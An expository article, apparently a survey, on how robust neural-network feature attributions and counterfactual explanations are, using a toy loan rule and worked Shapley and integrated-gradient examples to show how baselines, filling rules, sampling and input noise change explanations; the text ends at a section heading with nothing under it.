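# How robust are feature attributions and counterfactual explanations of neural networks?

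## What do attributions and counterfactual explanations claim, and what does it mean for them to be robust?

Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations are two common ways of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. A feature attribution assigns each part of the input (a pixel, a word, an entry on a form) a number for how much it contributed to the output. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input for which the model gives a specified different output. People want both kinds of explanation largely because neural networks compute their outputs from thousands to billions of learned weights, and nobody can tell the reasons for an output by reading the weights.

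Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations can both be fragile. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, worry about a doctor who sees software highlight one region of a tissue image as the sign of malignancy, then a quite different region in a second image that looks the same and gets the same diagnosis. The explanation has changed although nothing important has. Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, describe an applicant who is told that an extra 10,000 of income would have won her a loan. She earns it and applies again, but the lender has updated its model in the meantime. The new model may reject her, so the explanation, though unchanged, may no longer be true.

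### The network and a small loan rule

Once training is over, a neural network is a fixed function. It takes a vector of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and, in a classification task, produces one raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes only the difference $z$ between the logits matters, and the formula shrinks to $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

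A loan rule with two features, both in thousands, is enough to work through most of the ideas by hand. The model computes

$$\text{score} = \text{income} - 0.5 \times \text{debt}$$

and approves when the score is at least 30. An applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 20 scores 28, and the model refuses her. (In network terms this is a single unit with no hidden layers, whose logit for approval is the score minus 30.) The rule is linear: an extra thousand of income adds the same amount wherever one starts. Real networks bend, and where the bending matters the loan rule has to give way to other examples.

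Explaining an output requires choosing between the logit and the probability, and practice varies. Ghorbani and colleagues use the logit, as do Sarpong and Commey (2026) in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that puts the main methods into one notation. The choice matters because attributions of the probability shrink wherever the model is confident. The applicant's logit is −2, a 12 per cent probability of approval, and at that point extra income raises the probability at a rate of about 10 percentage points per thousand. For somebody with a score of 20, the rate is below a hundredth of a percentage point, though the logit rises just as fast for both. We therefore use $f(x)$ to mean the logit. For the loan, the score would work equally well, since it differs from the logit only by a constant, and subtracting a constant changes no attribution.

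### Four methods of attribution

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the slope of the logit in the direction of each feature:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Component $i$ of the gradient measures how fast the logit changes as feature $i$ alone changes. For the loan applicant the gradient is (1, −0.5), and because the rule is linear, it is the same for every other applicant. For a curved function, the gradient is exact only at the point where it is computed. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes the gradient as a model fitted to a domain of size zero, with limited predictive power.

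The gradient can also miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, although changing $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of the features (a black image, say), moves in a straight line to the actual input, and adds up the slopes on the way:

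$$\text{IG}_i = \Delta_i \int_0^1 \partial_i f(x' + t\Delta)\,dt, \qquad \Delta = x - x'$$

Here $\partial_i f$ is the slope for feature $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the feature's attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole rise in output. In general, integrated gradients sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The method therefore divides a difference in output among the features, whereas the gradient measures a rate of change.

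The gradient and integrated gradients give different attributions for the loan rule, even though the rule is linear. Take as the baseline an average applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 16 and a score of 32. Integrated gradients assign −2 to income and −2 to debt, which together account for the four points between the baseline and our applicant's score of 28. The gradient assigned +1 to income. Both income values are correct, because more income would raise her score and her below-average income has lowered it relative to the baseline. A reader who sees only "contribution of income", without the name of the method, could take it to mean either.

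The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features, and $v(S)$ is the output one would expect if only the features in the set $S$ were known. Let the features join in random order, credit each with the change in $v$ when it joins, and average over all orders. With $N$ for the set of all $d$ features, that gives

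$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this formula. They define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the known features, and usually approximate it by filling in the unknown features from reference data, as though features were independent. For a linear model, each feature's attribution is then weight × (value − mean), so with the same averages as before, the applicant again gets −2 and −2.

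Integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree on linear functions but can differ on nonlinear ones. Take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients attribute the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the path from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because neither can raise the minimum alone. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

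Under Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem, only the Shapley value meets three conditions: the values add up to the output, missing features get zero, and a feature whose contribution grows never gets a smaller value. But the theorem takes $v$ as given, and Sarpong and Commey point out that this leaves open the consequential choice of what it means for a feature to be absent. Exact calculation is also infeasible beyond about 20 features, because each added feature doubles the number of subsets, so software uses samples instead.

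LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, imitates the network near one input with something simpler. The procedure cuts the input into components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It makes many copies with random components switched off (the word deleted, the patch greyed out), runs the network on each copy, and fits a linear model $g$ in which copies closer to the original count for more:

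$$\arg\min_g \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the string of zeros and ones recording which components are on, $D$ is a distance, and $\Omega$ penalises long explanations. The attribution consists of the coefficients of $g$, the short weighted sum that best approximates the model in this neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues fit $g$ to the probability, but the procedure does not require this.

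A word can easily be switched off, but a loan model accepts only valid salaries, so switching off a salary has to mean replacing it with another one. Mittelstadt and colleagues see no clear way to choose the replacement. If we use the average applicant's salary and leave out the penalty, the regression fits the loan rule exactly and the coefficients are again −2 and −2. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular set of weights makes this kind of regression return Shapley values in general, but the weights that Ribeiro and colleagues chose do not.

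All four methods therefore need a background, which the explanation either holds fixed or compares the input with. The gradient uses the current values of the other features, integrated gradients uses the baseline, SHAP uses the reference data, and LIME uses the replacement values and the width $\sigma$ of the neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

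### Counterfactuals, facts and foils

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a model's output by describing a change to the input that would change the output, instead of assigning each feature a contribution. Their example is a person who was denied a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. In general form, the model returned one output because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned another if those variables had taken other stated values and everything else had stayed the same. This claim is only about the model, and making it requires neither knowledge of what causes what in the world nor an approximation of the model. Anyone with access to the model can check the claim by running the model on the altered input.

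Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, write the task as an optimisation. With $M(x)$ for the class that the model assigns, find the input $x^*$ that solves

$$\min_{x^*} \text{cost}(x, x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(x^*) \neq M(x)$$

A counterfactual must be valid, meaning that the model gives the altered input the target output. Proximity is measured by the distance between the altered input and the original, with a smaller distance meaning better proximity.

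For the loan applicant, the counterfactual is "income 40", since 40 − 10 = 30. A debt of 16 would also work, and so would an income of 39 with a debt of 18. The total absolute changes are 2, 4 and 3, so "income 40" is the closest by that measure. By straight-line distance, the nearest valid point is instead an income of 39.6 with a debt of 19.2, about 1.8 away. Which counterfactual is closest therefore depends on the chosen distance, and Wachter and colleagues think that several different counterfactuals will often help a person more than the nearest one. A person who uses a counterfactual to get a better decision is seeking recourse, and whether she can make the change may matter more to her than its size.

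"Income 40" answers the question of why the model refused rather than approved. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the outcome that occurred the fact and the alternative the foil. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought the terms into computer science with a review of how people explain things to each other. In his example, somebody asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action. A contrastive explanation explains why the fact occurred rather than a stated foil.

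Miller distinguishes the foil, which is a different outcome, from the counterfactual, which is a case in which the cause is different. For the loan, approval is the foil and "income 40" describes the altered cause. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that people often conflate the two. This does little harm when there are only two classes, since refusal then has only one foil. With more classes, different foils can require different counterfactuals. Suppose the lender sent scores of at least 29 but below 30 to a human officer. The counterfactual would then be an income of 39 for "why refused rather than reviewed?" and an income of 40 for "why refused rather than approved?"

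A contrastive answer can cite a feature of the input without giving an altered input. In another of Miller's examples, a program labels a picture as a beetle rather than a spider, and citing the six legs is enough to explain why. The answer would need to mention eyes and wings only if someone asked for everything that makes it a beetle.

### Staying similar and staying true

Robustness is how well an explanation holds up under a specified change, which can be to the background, the input or the model. For example, the explanation might use a different average applicant or baseline image, the applicant's income might turn out to be 38.1, or the lender might retrain the model. Mishra and colleagues sort the literature in much the same way, but they include the baseline in the settings of the explanation method. Jiang and colleagues use finer categories for counterfactuals. They separate a model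 that changes over time from a set of equally accurate models that exist at the same time, and they separate a small change in the original input from advice that a person follows inexactly.

What "holding up" means depends on the kind of explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues call an attribution fragile if someone can find an input that looks the same and gets the same label but a substantially different attribution. A common score in this spirit, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the attribution within a radius $r$ of the input:

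$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\; \|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|$$

Jiang and colleagues define a counterfactual as robust if it remains valid when conditions change. A common measure is the share of counterfactuals that still work after the model is retrained. Researchers usually judge counterfactuals by this kind of validity, but they call an attribution robust if it stays similar.

Retraining can leave an attribution nearly unchanged but invalidate a counterfactual, or the reverse. Suppose retraining moves the weight on debt from 0.5 to 0.6. The gradient barely changes, from (1, −0.5) to (1, −0.6). But the score for an income of 40 and a debt of 20 falls from 30 to 28, and the model refuses the applicant even though she reached the income the counterfactual specified. Suppose instead that the new model ignores debt and approves anyone with an income of 39 or more. The attribution to debt falls to zero, but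 an income of 40 still gets her the loan.

A valid counterfactual does not guarantee valid recourse. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) tested methods on inputs with missing values and scored the validity of the counterfactual and the recourse separately. All but one of the methods reached 100 per cent validity for the counterfactual. With one value missing, median recourse validity was 85.6 per cent for the methods designed for robustness and 71.3 per cent for the others.

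By convention, researchers usually test attributions for similarity and counterfactuals for whether they still hold, but there are exceptions. Mishra and colleagues also ask whether two nearly identical applicants get similar counterfactuals, which is the similarity test. Researchers can also ask whether an old attribution is still true of a new model. This matters because the attribution should have changed in the case where the model stopped using debt.

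### Measuring similarity

Whether an attribution stays similar depends on the measure of similarity used. Suppose the loan example has a third feature, years in the current job, and a small change moves the attributions to income, debt and years from (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) to (0.48, 0.50, 0.02).

| Measure | What it compares | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | the numbers themselves | 0.028 (0 = identical) |
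| Cosine similarity | the direction of the two vectors | 0.999 (1 = identical) |
| Top-1 overlap | the most important feature | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | the two most important, in any order | 1 |
| Spearman rank correlation | the whole ranking | 0.5 (1 = identical) |
| Kendall rank correlation | the order within each pair of features | 0.33 (1 = identical) |

The attributions have barely changed by distance or cosine, but a bank that tells applicants only their most important factor would now name debt instead of income. Multiplying every number by ten, by contrast, produces a large distance but doesn't change the rankings. The name "Kendall's coefficient" can also refer to two quantities. It is normally the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reversed order, which is 2/3 − 1/3 in the income and debt example. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*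 (2024) uses the name for only the share in the same order, which would be 0.67.

The choice of $k$ matters too. For images, Ghorbani and colleagues compare the top 1,000 pixels. They also take absolute values and scale the scores to sum to one before comparing, so the loan gradient (1, −0.5) becomes (0.67, 0.33). Changing the −0.5 to +0.5 would not affect the comparison, even though debt would now appear as an advantage. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) includes measures that count a feature as shared only if it has the same sign, others that require the same rank, and others that require both. Practitioners in that study said they regard the same top features in a different order as a disagreement. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

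A method that returned (1, −0.5) for every input and every model would score perfectly on all of these measures, but it would not be faithful, meaning that it would not describe what the model depends on. Precision, or how finely an explanation specifies its quantities, is different from both robustness and faithfulness. For example, "an income of 40" is exact to the pound, but changing one weight by 0.1 is enough to make it false.

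## Does an attribution depend on the background it is measured against?

The loan applicant's attributions of −2 for income and −2 for debt came from comparing her with an average applicant, whose income was 40 and whose debt was 16. Suppose the lender instead compares her with the average refused applicant, who has an income of 36, a debt of 24 and a score of 24. Her income and debt now each get +2, because she does better than the comparison group on both. The attributions changed even though she and the model did not, because a contribution is always relative to a background. The question "how much did her income contribute?" therefore has no single answer until someone specifies the background.

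Here you can see the difference from the totals, because the first pair of numbers sums to −4 and the second to +4. But two baselines can also give the same total. For example, the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ outputs 6 at the input (2, 3) and 0 at both of the baselines (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the Shapley values sum to 6 either way. With two features, each Shapley value is an average over only two orders in which the features can join.

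| | Baseline (1, 0) | Baseline (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature known | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 2 = 0 |
| Output with only $x_1$ known | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Output with only $x_2$ known | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0 × 3 = 0 |
| Output with both known | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | ½ (0 + 3) = 1.5 | ½ (4 + 6) = 5 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | ½ (3 + 6) = 4.5 | ½ (0 + 2) = 1 |

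The ranking reverses when the baseline changes, even though the model, the input and the total stay the same. Under the first baseline, $x_2$ starts at zero and the product stays at zero until $x_2$ takes its input value, so $x_2$ gets most of the credit. Under the second baseline, the same is true of $x_1$. Both columns are exact, so more computation would not reduce the difference between them.

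### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

With SHAP's reference data in place of a single baseline, the output for a set $S$ of known features is an average over the rows $Z$ of the background data $D$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D}\bigl[f(x_S, Z_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here the features not in $S$, written $\bar S$, take their values from the row. If half the rows in $D$ are (1, 0) and half are (0, 2), the Shapley values in the example are the averages of the two columns, 3.25 and 2.75.

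This way of filling is called marginal or interventional. It draws the missing features independently of the known ones, so it can combine a student's income with a property developer's debt. Conditional filling instead uses only values that go with what is already known:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The loan rule shows the difference. Suppose that people with higher incomes tend to have more debt, so that applicants with an income of 38 have an average debt of 15, and applicants with a debt of 20 have an average income of 42. Marginal filling ignores this relationship and still gives −2 for both income and debt. Under conditional filling, learning the applicant's income lowers the expected score only from 32 to 30.5, because a lower income also suggests a lower debt. Learning her debt alone leaves the expected score at 32. Averaging over both orders gives −2.75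 for income and −1.25 for debt, so income now looks more than twice as important as debt.

The two ways of filling in missing features are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent of each other. Sarpong and Commey report a theorem showing that, for some models with perfectly correlated features, the resulting Shapley values can differ by an arbitrary factor. In their view, a feature's Shapley value is underdetermined unless the filling rule is reported with it.

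### What different replacements bring out

Early work on the problem looked for a good way to represent a missing feature. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) gave the example of a medical model with blood sugar as an input. With a baseline of zero, which seems a natural choice, integrated gradients would give no importance to blood sugar in a patient whose level was zero, even though that level would be fatal. A black baseline image similarly hides the importance of black pixels. They tried blurred images, random noise, the possible image most distant from the input, and samples of training data as baselines. Averaging over many baselines reduced the tendency to overlook one colour but required choosing a distribution to average over, and they did not find a best baseline.

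Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, systematically compared pixel replacements, using a network that finds flood water in satellite radar images. The network, a U-Net, labels each pixel as water or land, where land means anything other than water. They trained and tested it on about 450 images from eleven floods. To score a patch of an image, they replaced its pixels, ran the network again, and measured how much the probability of water fell across the area the network had labelled as water, excluding the patch itself. The score is positive if the patch supported the prediction and negative if it opposed it.

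Researchers replaced image patches with the lowest value in the radar channel, the average value for land, a random value typical of the surroundings, a patch from another image, or the same pixels in shuffled order. In a group of images with wide rivers and a lot of water, using the land average gave water positive scores and land negative ones, while shuffling the pixels reversed the signs. A user who saw only one of these attribution maps would be too confident in its scores.

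The replacements change the image in different ways, which helps explain the contradiction. Painting water with the land average removes the dark, smooth surface that the network recognises. Shuffling keeps every pixel value, so open water stays dark, and it does the most damage along shorelines and in narrow rivers, where it mixes water with land. Water usually returns a weak radar signal, so filling a patch of land with the channel minimum makes it look like water to the network. The maps made with the channel minimum ranked land above water in every group of images.

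Agreement between replacements can also mislead. The land average, the random local value and the borrowed patch produced similar maps because, according to Schlegel and Hänsch, most of the dataset is land. A random patch from another image is therefore usually land too, so the three replacements amount to nearly the same comparison.

The score also depends on the size of the patch. Patches ranged from 8 to 128 pixels across, and larger ones got higher scores simply because they altered more of the image. A large square over a narrow river gives one score to the river and both its banks, so we can't tell which of them was responsible.

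Schlegel and Hänsch tested the maps by deleting regions from the most to the least relevant and measuring how quickly the water prediction got worse. The maps made with the channel minimum did poorly. In four of the five groups of images, the prediction held up until between 60 and 95 per cent of the regions had been deleted. Results for the other replacements depended on the scene, and none was best in every case. The deletion test also required a replacement for each region. They tried random noise, but the network classified it as water, so they switched to replacing water with average land and land with average water.

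### Running SHAP twice

SHAP can return different attributions for the same input even when the reference data is fixed, because the software normally fills in missing features from a small sample of that data and draws a new sample on each run. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) separately varied the random seeds for training the model and for drawing the background sample. Changing the training seed shows how much explanations differ between retrained models, and changing the background seed shows how much they differ for a single model.

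The experiments covered two small datasets, German Credit (988 applicants) and Diabetes (392 patients), and two large ones, ACS Income (45,960 people) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers). The models included decision trees, tree ensembles and two kinds of neural network. Each explanation used 100 background rows, a common setting in SHAP's documentation. Five runs for each input gave ten pairs to compare. The model seed generally made more difference than the explainer seed on the small datasets, and less on the large ones.

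A distance between two attributions means little without something to compare it with, so Hwang and colleagues built two reference scales out of random explanations. For the ordinary Euclidean distance they divided a fixed total of attribution, $T = 0.4$, at random among the features, using a Dirichlet distribution that gives feature $i$ a share $m_i$ on average, with most of the total going to roughly the top third of the features. The expected squared distance between two such random attributions is

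$$\frac{2T^2}{1+\kappa}\Bigl(1 - \sum_i m_i^2\Bigr)$$

where a larger $\kappa$ means less random variation. For rankings they used a Mallows model, which starts from one shared ranking and makes another less likely the more pairs of features it puts in a different order. They tried a range of settings for each scale and took the lowest result as the threshold.

The explanations looked very stable by Euclidean distance, with the share of comparisons above the threshold rounding to 0 per cent for all datasets and models. They looked less stable when compared by their sets of top three features. For the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tabular data, the share above the threshold was 24 per cent on ACS Income, 28 per cent on German Credit, 30 per cent on Diabetes and 49 per cent on Give Me Some Credit.

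Part of this contrast comes from the thresholds. For the ten features of Give Me Some Credit, the formula puts the lowest reference distance at about 0.125. Moving 0.08 of attribution, a fifth of the total, from one feature to another would give a distance below that. For rankings, replacing a single feature in the top three is enough to exceed the threshold. The 49 per cent is therefore how often two runs produced different sets of top three features, and the 0 per cent does not show that the attribution values barely changed.

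Comparing only the leading feature shows the same problem more directly and needs no threshold. On Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature differed between two runs for the same borrower and the same FT-Transformer 42.9 per cent of the time. On German Credit and Diabetes, it differed only 4.4 and 5.9 per cent of the time. The leading feature is more likely to change when the top attributions are nearly tied, as with income and debt in the earlier three-feature example.

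Hwang and colleagues found that explanations generally varied more for uncertain predictions (probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6) than for confident ones (at least 0.9 or at most 0.1). On Give Me Some Credit, however, explanations of confident predictions varied as much or more for several kinds of model. They suggest that confident predictions can have small attributions with small gaps between them. Only 6.7 per cent of the borrowers in that dataset had serious payment trouble. If the model's average output is close to that, a confident prediction of 3 per cent leaves fewer than four percentage points to divide among ten features, since Hwang and colleagues explain the probability here, not the logit. They do not claim to have shown that the rarity of such borrowers causes the variation.

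The most striking case is an applicant in German Credit to whom the model gave a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk. Two runs produced top-three lists with no feature in common. Over five runs, the size of the requested loan ranked from first to sixth, and the number of existing loans from second to eleventh. This applicant is an extreme example; for the median applicant, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

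### Noise, or a different question?

A larger background can remove much of this variation, but it takes more computation. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of top-three sets that changed fell from 49 to 19 per cent when the background grew from 100 rows to 1,600. On Diabetes, it rounded to zero when Hwang and colleagues used all 313 training rows. On German Credit, roughly 9 to 13 per cent of sets still changed for neural networks even with the full background. This may be because each run also samples subsets of the 16 features, as there are too many subsets for the software to try them all. Even with 100 rows, explaining 9,000 borrowers once took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

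The product example shows why a larger sample helps. Suppose again that half of the reference data are (1, 0) and half are (0, 2), so that the correct values are 3.25 and 2.75 and $x_1$ ranks first. A sample reverses the order if more than four sevenths of its rows are (1, 0). This happens about 7 per cent of the time with 100 rows and almost never with 1,600. But increasing the sample size does not help the lender decide whether (1, 0) and (0, 2) are the right rows to compare with.

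Compressing the background can also make results steadier. K-means groups similar rows and represents each group by its centre. Hwang and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the differences between runs, but also moved the explanations away from those computed with the full training data. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89 per cent of the K-means explanations had a different top three features from the full-data explanation, compared with 6 per cent under random sampling. The figures for neural networks are similar but harder to interpret, because some of the models' reconstructed outputs differed between the sampled and the full-data runs.

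K-means explanations are not necessarily wrong, but they compare the applicant with typical profiles, and the model's output for a typical profile need not equal its average output for the people that profile summarizes. In the product example, merging the two rows into their average, (0.5, 1), gives Shapley values of 3 and 2.5 on every run. These add up to 5.5 instead of 6 because the output at the merged row is 0.5 instead of 0. Someone who judged the method by repeatability alone would prefer it to random sampling without noticing that the applicant was being compared with something different.

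Sarpong and Commey propose a sequence of checks for two attributions that disagree. The researcher first confirms that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, then compares the backgrounds and filling rules and estimates each method's sampling error against a run with more samples. The researcher should report the disagreement as substantive only if it remains after these checks. They consider dependence on the baseline a fault only when a researcher conceals the baseline or presents the result as the one true attribution. That seems right, but it requires readers to know what the stated baseline implies.

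### Is any background privileged?

The most developed argument for favouring one choice over the others concerns the filling rule. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, which averages 40, but the application form also asks for tax paid, which determines income exactly. For an applicant with an income of 38, marginal filling attributes −2 to income and 0 to tax. Conditional filling attributes −1 to each, although the model never uses the tax figure. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) treats this as a decisive objection to conditional filling. Marginal filling corresponds to intervening on the model's inputs, while conditional filling turns a correlation in the data into an effect that the model does not have.

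Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither marginal nor conditional filling is right in general. Marginal filling is true to the model, conditional filling is true to the data, and the choice depends on the application. For example, someone checking whether a model's output tracks a sensitive characteristic through other features may prefer conditional filling, because it can give that characteristic credit even if it is not an input to the model. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the choice as a catch-22, because conditional filling requires a further model of how the features relate to each other, while marginal filling runs the network on combinations of features unlike anything in its training data.

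The causal argument is persuasive if the question is only which inputs the model uses, since it is hard to see why a tax field the model doesn't use should get half the credit. But the argument only settles how to fill in the missing features, not whose data to fill them from. Marginal filling is compatible with using either the average applicant or the average refused applicant, and these gave our applicant attributions with opposite signs.

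Using a faithfulness score to choose the background raises the same problem, because such scores typically delete the features that an attribution ranks highest and measure how far the output falls, so they need a replacement value too. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement. They proved that this happens even for linear models. In such a model, setting a feature to zero lowers the output by the feature's weight times its value, which favours integrated gradients. Adding random noise to the feature changes the output in proportion to the weight alone, which favours the plain gradient. None of the existing replacements they tested both removed the information in an image and kept the image reasonably close to what the network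 had seen in training. They designed a new replacement that balanced these two aims better, but it has to be computed for each model.

Changing the baseline can also alter attributions while hardly changing their faithfulness score. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) applies Shapley values to networks that approximate solutions of physical equations. Switching between a zero and a mean baseline hardly affected the faithfulness score, but the attributions for one sample of flow through porous ground differed greatly. The paper recommends choosing the baseline case by case, and using the mean where zero is physically impossible, as for the density of a material.

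A user study did not find a clearly best background either. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight backgrounds for Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The models being explained were logistic regressions and boosted trees, not neural networks. To keep sampling noise out of the comparison, they trained a separate network to produce the attributions for each background. No background reliably made the participants' decisions more accurate. Drawing each missing feature separately from the data raised the odds that participants called an explanation clear by about half relative to the average, while a baseline of zero cut those odds by more than 40 per cent. Compared with showing no explanation, conditional filling raised the odds of greater confidence by 58 per cent, but participants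 were not right more often.

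## Does an attribution change when the input barely changes?

Suppose the lender chooses one background and then finds that the applicant's income is 38.1, not 38. Under the loan rule, the gradient stays at (1, −0.5), and the Shapley value of her income rises from −2 to −1.9, matching the 0.1 rise in her score. With a neural network, however, the attribution can change completely while the output stays almost the same. A function of one variable can show how this happens.

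### A steady output with an unsteady slope

Take the function

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$$

The sine term adds a ripple of height 0.01, so the output always lies within 0.01 of $x$, and a graph of the function looks like a straight line. But the slope is

$$f'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(1000x)$$

which ranges from −9 to 11. At $x = 0$ the slope is 11. Half a ripple later, at $x = 0.00314$, it is −9, although the output has risen by only 0.00314. Somebody who read the gradient as an attribution would conclude that $x$ strongly raises the output at the first point and strongly lowers it at the second.

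The ripple is low, but it is also very narrow, which makes its sides steep. The slope itself changes even faster, at a rate of up to 10,000 per unit of $x$. This rate is the curvature. With many features, the Hessian matrix $H$ records it: the entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the slope for feature $i$ changes as feature $j$ changes. For a small change $\delta$ in the input, Ghorbani and colleagues use the approximation

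$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta$$

The loan rule is linear, so its gradient is the same at every input. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and its gradient jumps where they meet. For example, the gradient of the earlier network $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$ is 1 at $x = 0.999$ and 0 at $x = 1.001$.

Attributions are more fragile when the input has many features, because tiny changes to each feature add up. Ghorbani and colleagues derive this effect for a single unit, $f(x) = g(w \cdot x)$. If every feature shifts by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the gradient changes by a relative amount proportional to $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. If the $d$ weights are equal and the weight vector has length 1, that sum is $\sqrt d$, or about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Here, though, every component of the gradient changes by the same factor, so the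 ranking of the features stays the same. Changing the ranking requires at least two units with different weights.

Training can leave such slopes in a network because it rewards correct outputs on the data but constrains little the slopes in directions in which the data never vary. Suppose two fields on the loan form always contain the same income. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $5x_1 - 4x_2$ then all give the same score for any given real applicant, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4). *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves more generally that if the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, one can extend a function from that surface to the whole input space with any choice of slopes perpendicular to the surface.

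Integrated gradients avoid the problem in one dimension because completeness ties the single attribution to the output. With two features, completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. An example is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 0.01\sin(1000(x_1 - x_2))$ with a baseline of (0, 0). At the input (1, 1), integrated gradients attribute 11 to $x_1$ and −9 to $x_2$, but at (1.00314, 1) they attribute about 1 to each. On the path to (1, 1), $x_1 - x_2$ is always zero, so the slopes stay at their extremes. The path to (1.00314, 1) covers half a period of the sine, so the sine's contributions to the slopes cancel out. The Shapley values with the same baseline stay within about 0.01 of 1 at both inputs because the Shapley formula uses only outputs, not slopes. Shapley values can still jump if the output jumps at one of the filled-in inputs.

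### Measuring the change

Max-sensitivity measures how far an attribution can move within a radius $r$. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed measuring how fast it moves, with a local Lipschitz constant:

$$L(x) = \max_{0<\|y-x\|\le r} \frac{\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|}{\|y-x\|}$$

For the gradient of the sine function at $x = 0$, a radius of 0.01 gives a max-sensitivity of 20 and a Lipschitz constant of about 7,200. With a radius of 0.001, they fall to 4.6 and about 4,600. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say no value of the Lipschitz constant is ideal in general, and they use it only to compare methods.

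Some researchers treat stability as an axiom. Sarpong and Commey list a strong version, which requires one finite Lipschitz constant to hold for all inputs, and a weaker one, which requires the attribution to be continuous. They report that raw gradients satisfy neither in practice. But the strong version is not very demanding, because it allows any finite constant. For example, the gradient of the sine function satisfies it with a constant of 10,000.

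Researchers cannot check every nearby input, so they sample. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, adds random noise between $-r$ and $r$ and records both the largest and the average change. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of integrated gradients, scales each attribution to length 1, then draws ten noisy inputs with $r = 0.02$ and divides each change by the size of the noise. It calls the result max-sensitivity too, although the division makes it closer to a Lipschitz constant. As the paper notes, a maximum over a sample only approximates the worst case, and ten random directions in a space of thousands of pixels will rarely include the worst one.

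### What the first tests found

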